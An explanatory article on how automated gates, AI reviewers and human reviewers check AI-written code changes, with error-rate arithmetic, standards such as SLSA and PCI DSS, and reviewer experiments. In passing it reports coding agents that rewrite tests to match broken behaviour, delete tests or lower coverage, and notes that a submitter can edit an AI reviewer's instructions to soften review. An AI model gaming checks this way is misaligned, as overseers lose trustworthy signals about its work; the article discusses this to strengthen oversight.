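# Automated gates and human code review as checks on AI-assisted software changes

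## What human review and automated gates do, and how each can fail

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Michael Fagan formalised the practice at IBM in 1976 as a series of meetings with planning, preparation and follow-up. Most companies now use a lighter form, in which the author posts the change in a web tool and a colleague reads it, comments on particular lines and approves it. GitHub calls such a change a pull request, GitLab a merge request and Meta a diff. Google has required review since its early years. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 25,000 developers there were making over 20,000 changes each workday.

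An automated gate is a check that software runs and that blocks a change unless the change passes. Teams have long used such gates alongside human review, but having AI write the changes is new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026. The share looks much lower across the industry. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton attributed 10.8% of merge requests at more than 700 software companies to AI agents as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Woodruff (2026) notes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that they have since extended their data to August 2026, so that share may have moved.

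### The path of one change

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) to stop customers from claiming the same refund twice. The agent edits four files, writes tests and opens a pull request.

The tests run first. Each one runs the code on a set input and compares the result with the expected one, so the tests catch a double refund only if somebody wrote a test for that case. Here the agent wrote the new tests. If it took "same refund" to mean the same amount rather than the same order, the code and the tests contain the same mistake and every test passes.

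Static analysis software looks for defects, such as a database query that an attacker could tamper with or a variable that is never set, without running the code. Google's static analysis platform, Tricorder, had 110 analysers covering more than 30 languages at the time of the 2018 study. General analysers like these contain no information about a shop's refund policy, so they can't check whether the code follows it.

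An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and reports defects. GitHub offers one called Copilot code review, which usually finishes in under 30 seconds. Copilot takes its instructions for a repository from the branch that contains the change, so whoever submits a change can also edit the instructions for reviewing it. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but someone could also use it to make the review more lenient.

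Then a colleague reads the description, the edited lines and the check results so far, and approves the change or asks for edits. At Google, one reviewer is usually enough, and the median change was 24 lines long. If the shop requires approvals, the engineer who asked for the refund fix cannot give one, because GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the pull request.

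GitHub's *About protected branches* describes merge rules that let an administrator require a certain number of approvals, a list of passed checks, or approval from a designated code owner. A required check satisfies the rule even if it ends as "skipped" or "neutral" rather than "successful". Anyone with write access can set a check's result unless the administrator has tied that check to a specific app. Under the "loose" setting, a change doesn't have to be tested against the latest shared code, so two changes that each pass can break the program when combined.

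After the merge, the shop can still release the new version in stages, starting with a small share of customers and watching for errors before widening the release. If refunds go wrong, the team can revert the change, or undo it in the shared code, but this does not recover money the shop has already paid out.

| Where the change can stop | What decides | Does it block? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
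| Tests | Fixed rule | If the merge rule requires them | Before the merge |
| Static analysis | Mostly fixed rules | If the merge rule requires it | Before the merge |
| AI reviewer | A model's judgement | Only if its verdict counts | Usually before |
| Human approver | A person's judgement | Only if the merge rule requires approval | Usually before |
| Merge rule | Fixed rule | Yes, except for exempt people | At the merge |
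| Staged release | Error thresholds or a person | Stops the wider release | After the merge |
| Revert | Usually a person | Undoes the change | After the merge |

Whether an automated check blocks a change, whether it follows fixed rules and when it runs are separate choices. At Google, a failed pre-commit check, such as a broken test, stops the change until the developer explicitly overrides it, while many Tricorder results appear on the same page but are only advisory. Human review can be advisory too. Sadowski and colleagues point out that Microsoft's review tool CodeFlow let authors submit changes without approval, and some open-source projects let trusted contributors commit first and get their review afterwards.

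Copilot can act as an adviser or a gatekeeper, depending on a setting that doesn't change the model or its mistakes. By default it only comments. Since September 2026 administrators have been able to count its approval towards the required number and limit this to chosen file paths, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If the shop requires one approval and lets Copilot's count, that approval is enough to admit the refund change. If Copilot withholds approval, a person has to decide.

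An AI reviewer's mistakes differ in kind from a fixed rule's. A rule gives the same verdict on the same code, and when it fails, someone can usually find and fix the gap. An AI reviewer also runs without a person, but its verdict is a judgement, so it can report a defect that does not exist, overlook a real one, or answer differently on a second run. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review should no longer be mandatory, but he concedes that an unsure person will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with how language models commonly behave.

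### Two ways to be wrong

A check can let a bad change through or stop a good one. Take 100 changes, of which ten are defective:

| | Defective changes (10) | Sound changes (90) |
|---|---|---|
| The check stops | 7 | 9 |
| The check lets through | 3 | 81 |

The miss rate is the share of defective changes that a check lets through. If it lets through 3 of 10 defective changes, its miss rate is 30%. The false-block rate is the share of sound changes that the check stops. If it stops 9 of 90 sound changes, its false-block rate is 10%. Judging a check requires both rates, because a reviewer who approves everything has a false-block rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

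The practical effect of the two rates depends on how common defects are. If the same check runs on 1,000 changes and only ten are defective, it stops seven bad changes and 99 good ones, or about fourteen wrong stops for each right one. Engineers who see that ratio will soon expect the next block to be wrong too.

The check in the table approves 84 of the 100 changes, a rate of 84%. A far worse check, which stops one defective change and fifteen sound ones, has the same approval rate but misses nine of the ten defects. A rising approval rate may therefore mean better code or less attentive reviewers. Review rates also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of independent review for agent-written changes on GitHub is above or below the rate for human-written changes depending on whether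 the developer who invoked the agent is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

Comment counts mislead for a different reason. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 78 (14%) were about defects, while 29% were about making code tidier or more readable. The 14% is a share of the comments written. It can't be read as a detection rate because nobody knows how many defects those changes contained. The number of comments also varies with the author's experience. At Google, developers in their first year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Most Google changes got no comment beyond the approval, which could mean either that the change was clean or that the reviewer didn't read it.

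To compute a miss rate, somebody has to know which changes were defective, either by planting the defects or by waiting for them to cause trouble. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old changes and estimated that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a miss rate of about two thirds, but on a hard sample, since those bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time. Anthropic gives no matching figure for how often the tool would have wrongly blocked sound changes.

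A second check helps only to the extent that it catches defects the first one misses. If two checks each miss 30% of defects and their misses are unrelated, 9% get past both (0.3 × 0.3), but if they miss the same defects, 30% still get through. A second check also adds false blocks. If each check wrongly blocks 10% of sound changes and these errors are unrelated, the pair blocks 19%. Monperrus acknowledges the risk of shared blind spots when one model family both writes and reviews the code, and he proposes requiring several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, to agree before sign-off. This risk is now common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review,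 sponsored the survey.

### What review is for besides defects

Code review has purposes besides finding defects, so the two error rates are not enough to judge it. In the Microsoft survey of 873 programmers and testers, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, while 39% ranked improving the code first. The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was code other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), research software engineers named code quality and knowledge sharing most often.

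One purpose of human review is to judge intent and design. Tests can't determine, for example, whether a shop should refuse a second refund outright or pass the claim to its staff. An AI reviewer can compare the code with the written request, which helps if the request was right. People also find it hard to judge intent. Reviewers at Microsoft described understanding the reason for a change as their main difficulty, and 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer. AI-written code may make this harder because it often has no human author who formed the intent and can explain it.

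Review also spreads knowledge, so that more than one person can repair the refund code at night. Monperrus expects agents to do this better by writing explanations and summaries when code is merged, though he grants that teams would need pair programming or mentoring to replace the informal conversation they'd lose. The harder problem is that an explanation teaches only those who read it, and a required approval is one of the few things that makes a busy engineer read. A gate is better for simply making people aware of a change. For example, teams at Google can configure pre-commit checks to add mailing lists to a change automatically.

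Automated gates also cannot take responsibility for a change. A merge rule can require the owner of the payment code to approve a change and can record the approval, but a person has to answer to the finance department afterwards. Monperrus himself keeps human approval for regulated code, where a named person must bear legal accountability. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) quotes developers from his earlier research who wanted AI to flag risky changes but not to take final accountability.

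A gate can enforce conventions, notify people of changes and catch some defects in place of a human reviewer. It can also partly help with design and ensure that someone is responsible for each change.

### Tired reviewers and exceptions

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention of a person who must approve many items, most of them harmless. It is a risk for both code reviewers and users who answer permission prompts from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. At Meta, where the number of changes per developer is growing fast, some reviewers face thousands of pending reviews. Agarwal and colleagues used a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads to develop a theory of how review load harms code review. In their theory, reviewers under load skim to get through the queue. Load also wears down their willingness to do the job well, which makes them skim more. Polished AI code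 adds to the problem because it looks safe. The theory rests on what practitioners write in public, some of it vendor advocacy, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims for others to test.

A related failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The colleague who sees green ticks beside the refund change may read it less closely, even though the ticks reflect only what the tests and analysers cover. In the table's terms, a tired or trusting reviewer misses more and blocks less. This shortens the queue and raises the approval rate, which can look like an improvement on a dashboard.

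Fatigue does not affect automated gates, but people can make exceptions to them. An exception, also called an override, waiver or bypass, is a decision to let a change or action past a check that would otherwise apply. Exceptions have to be possible because the check in the table wrongly stops nine sound changes, one of which may be an urgent repair. They are often easy to make. On GitHub, a protected branch's restrictions do not apply to administrators by default, and anyone with write access can dismiss a blocking review when the reviewer is unavailable. Exceptions can also raise the miss rate. If the check stops seven of ten defective changes and staff let three of those seven through, six of the ten get through, so the overall miss rate is 60%, whatever rate the vendor measured for the check alone.

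Suppose the shop's reviewers have begun approving changes on sight and its senior engineers override a gate twice a week. A blocking check could replace the reviewers, work alongside them, or decide which changes they see. Whether it should replace them depends on whether it misses fewer defects than they do now, and on who takes over the other purposes of review. Using both helps if they miss different defects and if false blocks stay rare enough that overriding them doesn't become a habit. To decide which changes reviewers see, the check would use a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a failure. It would send the refund fix to a person and let a spelling correction through without review. The important measure for this option is the miss rate among changes that no person opens.

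## The arguments for gates, for people and for both

### The case for gates

People who want automated gates to replace reviewers usually start by arguing that reviewers get tired, while a gate applies the same test to every change. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle payment cards. It relies on code review, but calls it "a tiring process" and advises companies to watch their reviewers' workload. Artie Shevchenko, whose conference talk is the subject of InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era*, thinks each reviewer has a personal threshold beyond which fatigue grows exponentially, though he gives no measurements.

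An automated gate also repeats its mistakes. A scanner with no pattern for a certain kind of password will miss every one that appears in the code, whereas a tired reviewer who misses one may catch the next. Coding agents can make this worse, because an agent may submit hundreds of changes that all contain the same flaw, one the gate can't detect. An AI reviewer used as the gate is less consistent, because its output can vary on the same input, as the PCI Security Standards Council warns in its guidance on AI.

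Fixed gates also apply the same rules to every author, whereas a junior engineer may hesitate to block a director's change. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, wants teams to keep such gates strict because a confident explanation cannot change their result. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, goes further. He works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and he argues that assurance comes from the deployment pipeline, not from the person who approves the change. If nobody has turned a security requirement into an automated check, he says, code review will never ensure that the code meets it. He proposes policy-as-code, meaning written rules that the pipeline applies to every deployment.

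People still have to write those rules, and a gate checks only what they can specify. The online shop can write a rule against storing card numbers in a log, but it would struggle to write one against refund logic that will confuse customers. Bristowe's argument assumes that a team can write down the important requirements, which is more plausible for security standards than for product behaviour.

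AI has most strengthened the argument that automated gates can handle more code than human reviewers can. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, contrasts an agent that writes 500 lines in five seconds with an engineer who needs 30 minutes to review them properly. The figures are illustrative, but at that pace one person could review only sixteen such changes in an eight-hour day, with no time for other work. Paying for more computing to run automated checks is far easier than hiring more senior engineers.

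False blocks also increase with volume, and each one interrupts somebody who did nothing wrong. People then look for a way around the rule or ignore it. The UK's Ministry of Justice once required approvals and code-owner review across its GitHub repositories, even for administrators. The ministry's *ADR-005 Github Standards Branch Protection* records that the rule did not suit every team's way of working and that many teams were accepting non-compliance, so the ministry changed it. That rule concerned human approvals rather than defect detection, but people are likely to respond the same way to a scanner that is often wrong. GitLab advises its staff that if many exceptions have similar reasons, the criteria probably need adjusting.

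Finally, gates leave a record. The TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that turns a written request into a specification with machine-checkable criteria, produces the code, runs the checks and signs a record of how it made the result. An auditor can then see which checks ran, while most human reviews leave less evidence of what was checked.

But a pass is only as reliable as the check, and an author can satisfy a check without meeting its purpose. Osmani describes agents that change a program's behaviour and then rewrite the tests to match the broken behaviour. Agents may also remove tests or lower the share of code that tests must cover. He recommends reading changes to tests first and using mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately breaks a line of code to see whether any test fails. OpenFab writes both the code and the acceptance criteria. Like the agent that wrote its own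 refund tests, it could misread the request, and it could then put a valid signature on code that doesn't do what was asked.

### The case for people

A person can ask whether a change should exist at all. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, gives the example of a flawless reorganisation of code for a feature that the company will cancel next quarter. He thinks no AI reviewer would point out the waste. His company, Mergify, sells merge automation, so he has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. But the example is weaker than it looks, because only the human reviewer knows about the cancellation. A company could give its AI reviewer the product plan. It's harder to supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a payment engineer's memory that the bank reports some refunds a day late.

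That memory is also the strongest argument for relying on people to notice what no rule covers. Osmani thinks models rarely flag a requirement that nobody thought to write down, and he expects this gap to last. The claim is hard to test, because anyone who builds a test must first write down the missing requirement.

Critics of human review mostly accept that people can do these things, but doubt that they do them while working through a queue. Bristowe asks whether anyone can reasonably evaluate a 40,000-line change, and points out that splitting it into 4,000 small ones doesn't help, since a reviewer can read every piece and still miss that the whole is wrong. He also quotes the software engineer Jez Humble, who joked that code reviews had always involved a lot of theatre. Thoughtworks expects overloaded reviewers either to approve changes immediately or to quibble about style, and concludes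 that line-by-line human audit cannot survive.

Bristowe and Thoughtworks would both keep people involved. Bristowe says he doesn't want to remove code review, which he still values for design problems and for training junior engineers. Thoughtworks wants people to write the limits within which agents work, use tests as the specification, and program together on difficult designs. People would also reconsider the architecture when an agent breaks one of the limits.

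Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta, has moved human judgement to the start of the process. According to Osmani, Chen works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day, and has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents against them, and lets an automated gate check the results before they merge. He steps in when an agent gets stuck. This answers part of the argument for people, since a human has decided that each change should exist. That decision doesn't cover problems that become visible only once the code exists. Osmani thinks the method suits Chen because he has no large team and no ten-year-old system to protect.

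Other organisations want a person to read everything. atsec, a security firm that the PCI Security Standards Council profiled, requires the responsible employee to review all AI-generated output in detail, including code. In *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, a discussion among developers of the LLVM compiler tools, the proposers asked for an exception to a draft AI policy. One participant objected that the author of a pull request is responsible for all of it, however they produced it, and must check it before asking for a reviewer's time. Both positions give the duty to check to whoever used the AI, not to a second person.

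### What an unread approval is worth

Osmani no longer expects a human to read every line, but he insists that a human take responsibility for the merge, because a company can't hold a model accountable or call it when something breaks overnight. Suppose the shop's payment lead approves the refund change without opening it, and the change refunds 300 customers twice. The log records her approval, but she can't explain the code, and her approval did nothing to prevent the mistake.

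Her name is still of some use because the finance department has somebody to call, and a person who expects that call may read the next change more carefully. This only works if she has time to read. If she has eighty changes waiting, the manager who let the queue grow is arguably more responsible than she is.

An unread approval is even less useful against sabotage. PCI DSS calls for companies to separate roles so that two people would have to collude to hide fraud. If colleagues approve changes without reading them, a dishonest engineer can act alone. The approval record is then harmful because it leads auditors to believe that two people checked the change.

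A person can, however, answer for a process without reading each change. A manager might examine a gate's miss rate, decide which files it may approve alone, and accept responsibility for that decision. The PCI Security Standards Council's AI guidance leaves room for this. It calls for a responsible human to authorise the use of AI for installing software patches, but depending on the risk, that can mean anything from one blanket approval to a separate approval for each system. Giving a blanket approval is more honest than approving each change without reading it, but it carries real accountability only if the manager has the evidence to judge the gate and the power to switch it off.

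### Whether two-party rules accept an automated approver

Some standards require two people to agree on a change, and their wording determines whether a gate can be one of the two. SLSA is a framework of security levels for software supply chains. SLSA's *Source* covers how changes enter a shared codebase, and its highest level, Level 4, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human, which rules out a gate. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. So if a coding agent uploads the refund fix under its own account, two people must review it, including any edits made during the review.

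The project's contributors disagreed about this level. In its drafting notes, SLSA (2025) called two-party review the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code, but acknowledged that small projects would find it very hard to adopt. The drafters made it the top level so that a project with one maintainer could still reach the other three. They also suggested that reviewers focus on security rather than matters such as variable names. SLSA (2025) invited comments until 24 November 2025 on a late draft of version 1.2, which introduced these source levels.

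The scheme allows for automation in two places. Level 3 requires an organisation to enforce its own technical controls, which could include tests or an AI reviewer. At Level 4, an organisation may also give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception that lets it merge changes without two-party review. The scheme's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates outside software packages. The exception applies to the robot's own changes, and its approval of other people's changes still does not count as human approval.

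An organisation might try to extend the exception to a general coding agent. Under the definition, a robot is limited to explicitly defined contexts, and nobody may unilaterally influence its identity or codebase. An agent that takes instructions from any engineer seems to violate the spirit of the second condition, although a prompt is not strictly part of a codebase.

OpenSSF Scorecard is a tool that rates the security practices of open-source projects. According to its May 2024 documentation, it gave no credit for reviews by bots, including AI, because they give no confidence that a second person understands the change if the author becomes unavailable. But the tool cannot test whether a human reviewer understands the change. It accepts a recorded approval, or even just a merge by someone other than the committer, so an approval given without reading the change counts as much as a careful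 review.

PCI DSS allows more automation. Version 4.0.1 became the only active version after 31 December 2024, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. It requires companies to review custom software before release, either manually, automatically or with a combination of the two. In a manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and cannot be the author. Management must also approve the code before release, and the approver can be neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves three people. The requirement does not specify a reviewer or approver for an automated review.

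Semgrep, which sells automated controls, argues in *From Gatekeepers to Guardrails* that a company can use the standard's "customized approach" to show that such a control is at least as secure as a manual review. The argument is hardly necessary for code review, because the ordinary requirement already allows automation.

This doesn't let a company remove people from the whole process. PCI DSS also expects companies to authorise all changes and to separate roles so that they deploy only reviewed and approved changes. The Council's non-binding AI guidance says that AI should not give management-level approvals, because it cannot accept responsibility, and that companies should not fully automate the path from writing software to deploying it. AI may inform the person who approves. A card-handling company can therefore let a gate do the code review, but a person should still authorise the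 release.

### How the errors combine

The numbers in this example are invented. A company receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective. Its reviewer misses 40% of the defective changes and wrongly stops none of the sound ones. Its gate misses 50% of the defective changes and blocks 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer alone lets 20 defective changes through. The gate alone lets 25 through and wrongly blocks about 48 of the 950 sound changes.

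If a change must pass both, a defect gets through only when both miss it. The result depends on the gate's miss rate among the 20 defects that the reviewer missed. Call that rate *c*:

defects through = 50 × 0.40 × *c* = 20*c*

If the two sets of misses are independent, the gate does as well on those 20 defects as on any others, so *c* is 50% and 10 get through. If the gate also misses all 20, *c* is 100% and all 20 get through, the same as with no gate. In the best case, the gate catches all 20, so *c* is zero and none get through. The gate's overall miss rate is 50% in all three cases, so testing the gate alone can't show which case applies. The gate and the reviewer have to judge the same items, as people and a classifier did in one experiment on dangerous commands.

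Osmani cites an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 locations flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, which Osmani takes as a reason to run different tools together. If every flag marked a real defect, the average tool missed more than 70% of the defects that the four found together. If many flags were false alarms, the lack of overlap is little evidence of how many defects each tool missed.

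If the volume triples to 3,000 changes, with 5% still defective, and the overloaded reviewer's miss rate rises to 70%, the reviewer alone lets through 105 of the 150 defects, more than five times as many as before. The gate alone still misses half of the defects, or 75, so it is now the better check, although the reviewer was better at the old volume.

Together, the gate and the reviewer let through about 53 defects if their misses are independent. If the reviewer misses everything the gate misses, 75 get through, the same number as with the gate alone. The example assumes the gate stays as effective as it was, which may be optimistic if agents begin to write kinds of defects it wasn't designed to catch.

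### What exceptions do to the miss rate

These figures assume that nobody lets a change past the gate. Suppose the gate misses a share *m* of defective changes and people waive the check for a share *e* of them. The waived changes all get through. The gate still checks the rest, a share of 1 − *e*, and misses *m* of those. Adding the two groups gives:

effective miss rate = *m*(1 − *e*) + *e*

With *m* at 10% and *e* at 5%, the effective miss rate is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 14.5%. Even a perfect gate would let through 5%. Halving the gate's own miss rate would lower the effective rate to 9.75%, and ending the waivers would lower it to 10%. A company might therefore gain about as much from tightening its exceptions as from buying a gate with half the miss rate.

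Engineers can't calculate *e* from a log of waivers, because *e* covers only defective changes, and nobody knows at the time which changes are defective. If engineers waive the check for rushed repairs, and rushed repairs contain more defects than usual, *e* will be higher than the waiver rate in the log. If they waive only obvious false alarms, *e* could be close to zero even when waivers are common.

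### Four ways to combine a gate and a reviewer

The table applies the invented numbers to four designs, with the reviewer alone for comparison. It assumes that misses are independent, that the reviewer misses 70% when reading nearly all of the 3,000 changes, and that nobody waives the gate except in the last row.

| Design | Defects through, of 1,000 changes | Defects through, of 3,000 changes | Changes a person reads, of 3,000 | Sound changes blocked, of 3,000 |
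|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 20 | 105 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Gate instead of reviewer | 25 | 75 | 0 | 143 |
| Gate before reviewer | 10 | 53 | About 2,780 | 143 |
| Gate that routes risky changes to a reviewer | 23 | 69 | 990 | 0 |
| Reviewer who may overrule the gate | 10 to 20 | 53 to 105 | 3,000 | 0 to 143 |

Monperrus would replace the reviewer with automated checks for most code, and Chen already does. Shevchenko proposes a limited version in which engineers merge their own changes to code they own if an AI approves, and notify the other owners. He thinks this would encourage engineers to earn ownership. It also requires small teams, because if there are only a few owners, they will spend their time reviewing everyone else's changes. In the example, the gate alone does better than the reviewer alone only after the volume rises, so the case for replacement depends heavily on how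 badly the current reviewers are doing.

Putting the gate before the reviewer catches the most defects, and it suits organisations that need both a technical check and a named person. OpenFab, for example, requires a set number of human approvals after the automated checks, so nobody can merge their own change alone. Osmani recommends the most extensive version for payment code, with tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a human who owns the system. But this design does little to shorten an overloaded reviewer's queue, because the gate stops about 73 of the first 1,000 changes and many of those will return after repair.

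Routing changes by risk reduces the amount of code people have to read. Danjou would merge routine updates to outside software automatically if they pass the checks, spot-check simple reorganisations of code, and save careful review for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. Osmani also varies the number of checks with how serious a mistake would be, and Meta routes changes by a risk score. But it is difficult to decide what counts as low risk. An update to an outside package may change one line in the company's files while bringing in thousands of lines that nobody there has read.

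A router also needs a lower threshold than a blocking gate. If the company used its existing gate as the router, the 25 defects that the gate misses would merge unread, and the reviewer would miss 10 of the 25 that the gate flags. The total of 35 is more than the reviewer would miss alone. A false alarm from a router only adds some reading time, so the company can tolerate many more of them. The router in the table flags 90% of defective changes and 30% of sound ones. At the higher volume, the reviewer reads 990 changes, about the original workload, so the table keeps the reviewer's miss rate at 40%. Fifteen defects merge unread, and the reviewer misses another 54.

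The router also needs a sensible rule for checks that do not run. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* require human approval if any specified security scanner has not produced a report, whereas GitHub's merge rule counts a skipped check as a pass.

Letting the reviewer overrule the gate deals with false blocks, which any strict gate will produce. Osmani would allow this when the gate is an AI reviewer, whose verdicts he treats as information for a person to weigh, but would keep fixed rules strict. The risk is that the reviewer will also overrule correct blocks. At the original volume, the gate stops 10 defects that the reviewer missed, all in changes the reviewer believes are sound. If the reviewer trusts that first impression and overrules the gate each time, these 10 defects also get through, and the total returns to 20.

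A company can reduce this risk by having someone other than the approving reviewer decide on exceptions, or by asking for evidence that the gate was wrong. It can also treat blocking and approving differently. The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance lets AI take "fail-secure" actions on its own, such as isolating a system under attack, as long as companies consider how someone could misuse that power. By the same reasoning, an AI reviewer could block a change by itself, but approval would be left to a person. The company would still need enough people to examine the blocks, because otherwise an attacker or a faulty model could stop all work by rejecting every change.

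## Experiments on how many defects human reviewers find

The last example used an invented figure, a reviewer who missed 40% of defects. Researchers measure real miss rates by giving people code with known defects and counting how many each person reports.

### Reading code and testing it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested how many faults programmers found in four programs. The participants were 32 professionals, who wrote ground software for satellites at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland. The programs ran from about 150 to 365 lines and together contained 34 faults. The original programmers had made most of these faults, and the researchers planted others. The 1987 journal version of the study is better known.

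Each person checked three programs, using a different method on each. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong results. In structural testing, they chose inputs to make the program run every statement at least once, and only then saw the specification.

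The professionals found about half of the faults overall. They found about 16 percentage points more by reading the code than by the two kinds of testing on average. Since everyone used all three methods, they must have found roughly 60% by reading and missed 40%, which happens to be the miss rate in the invented example. Individual results ranged from every fault in a program to none.

Reading tied with functional testing in one group of students, and all three methods did equally well in the other. Basili and Selby also cite two experiments from the 1970s that disagree with theirs. In Myers's experiment, review by three people found no more defects than testing and took more effort. In Hetzel's, reading did worse than testing. Both experiments used different reading techniques from Basili and Selby's, so how reading compares with testing may depend on the technique.

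The methods also caught different kinds of faults, which is the more useful result for combining checks. Across all 74 people, readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while testers found less than a third. Functional testers found about two thirds of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, while readers found fewer than half. A reader and a set of tests therefore miss only some of the same faults, so using both should catch more than using either alone.

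The testers also overlooked visible failures, reporting only about 70% of the faults that their own test runs had exposed. An automated test reports such failures, provided somebody has specified the right expected result.

After finishing a program, the professionals guessed what share of its faults they had found. The average guess was 75%, but the true figure was 50%. The readers' guesses tracked their results most closely, with a correlation of 0.79, while the functional testers' guesses were unrelated to their results. A reviewer who approves a change is making a similar guess that nothing important remains. The readers had some idea of how well they had done, but they were following a taught method on a complete program with a written specification, and few pull request reviewers have all three.

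### Security flaws that reviewers overlook

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite an earlier experiment as a sign that even a review devoted to security catches relatively little. In it, 30 hired developers examined a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer may look good partly because they object readily. Such a reviewer has a lower miss rate and a higher false-block rate.

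Braz and colleagues recruited developers online and told them only that the study was about improving code review. The 146 people whose results they kept each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that managed employees' holidays. By random assignment, 80 of them got a version open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. The other 66 got a version that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

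Of the 80 reviewers whose code contained an SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the other 66, whose code contained an unchecked quantity, only 14 (21%) found it. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, and the same kind of fix removes them. But developers know the pattern of an SQL injection from textbooks, and the reason reviewers gave most often for finding it was that it is common and easy to notice. The unchecked quantity has no such pattern, so a reviewer has to imagine the attack. Both versions of the code also contained an ordinary bug in a corner case, which 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found.

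These reviewers came from one pool and reviewed nearly identical changes, yet the miss rate was 35% for one flaw and 79% for the other, so it makes little sense to quote a single miss rate for human review. A company that wants to know whether a gate would catch more defects than its reviewers has to compare the two separately for each kind of defect.

Many of the reviewers who missed the flaws said that they had been checking whether the code was correct or well organised. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether an instruction would redirect them. Their change of 160 lines registered users of a web service and had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned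 150 reviewers to four groups:

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The request and a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

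Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who got the request were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups by the number of reviewers who found a flaw for each one who didn't. Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12% without the request to 54% with it, or about four and a half times as much. This is still a big effect for one sentence of instruction. The only reviewer who found the password without being asked worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers in logs.

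Some of the other reviewers had assumed that security was somebody else's job. One expected "some separate security assessment". Reviewers in a company with a security gate could easily assume the same, and they would be partly right. In a separate study, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners and interviewed ten developers, and found that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in review. The low figures in the first row of the table are therefore probably closer to everyday review than the figures in the rows below.

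But asking reviewers to look for one kind of defect may draw their attention away from others. The researchers in the 2022 experiment had removed every defect except the two vulnerabilities from the change, so the results can't show whether the instructed reviewers would have overlooked more ordinary bugs. Reviewers at an online shop who were told to concentrate on security might catch the logged password but miss the double refund.

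The checklists made no measurable difference, although 32 of the 76 people who had one said that it helped. A checklist can remind reviewers to ask whether the encryption is sound, but they still need the knowledge to answer. The main reason people gave for missing MD5 despite a checklist was that they didn't know enough. One had considered the choice of method during the review and judged it a good one.

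Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves of the University of Zurich studied 70 participants and found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the less favourable result of the 2022 experiment. Efficiency depends on reviewers' effort as well as on what they find, and the 2022 experiment compared checklist users with reviewers who already knew to look for security issues.

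### File order, size and time

GitHub and Gerrit, another widely used review tool, list the files in a change alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined whether that order matters. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files shown earlier received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of lines added. Comments are only a sign of attention, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they swapped the positions of the files containing defects.

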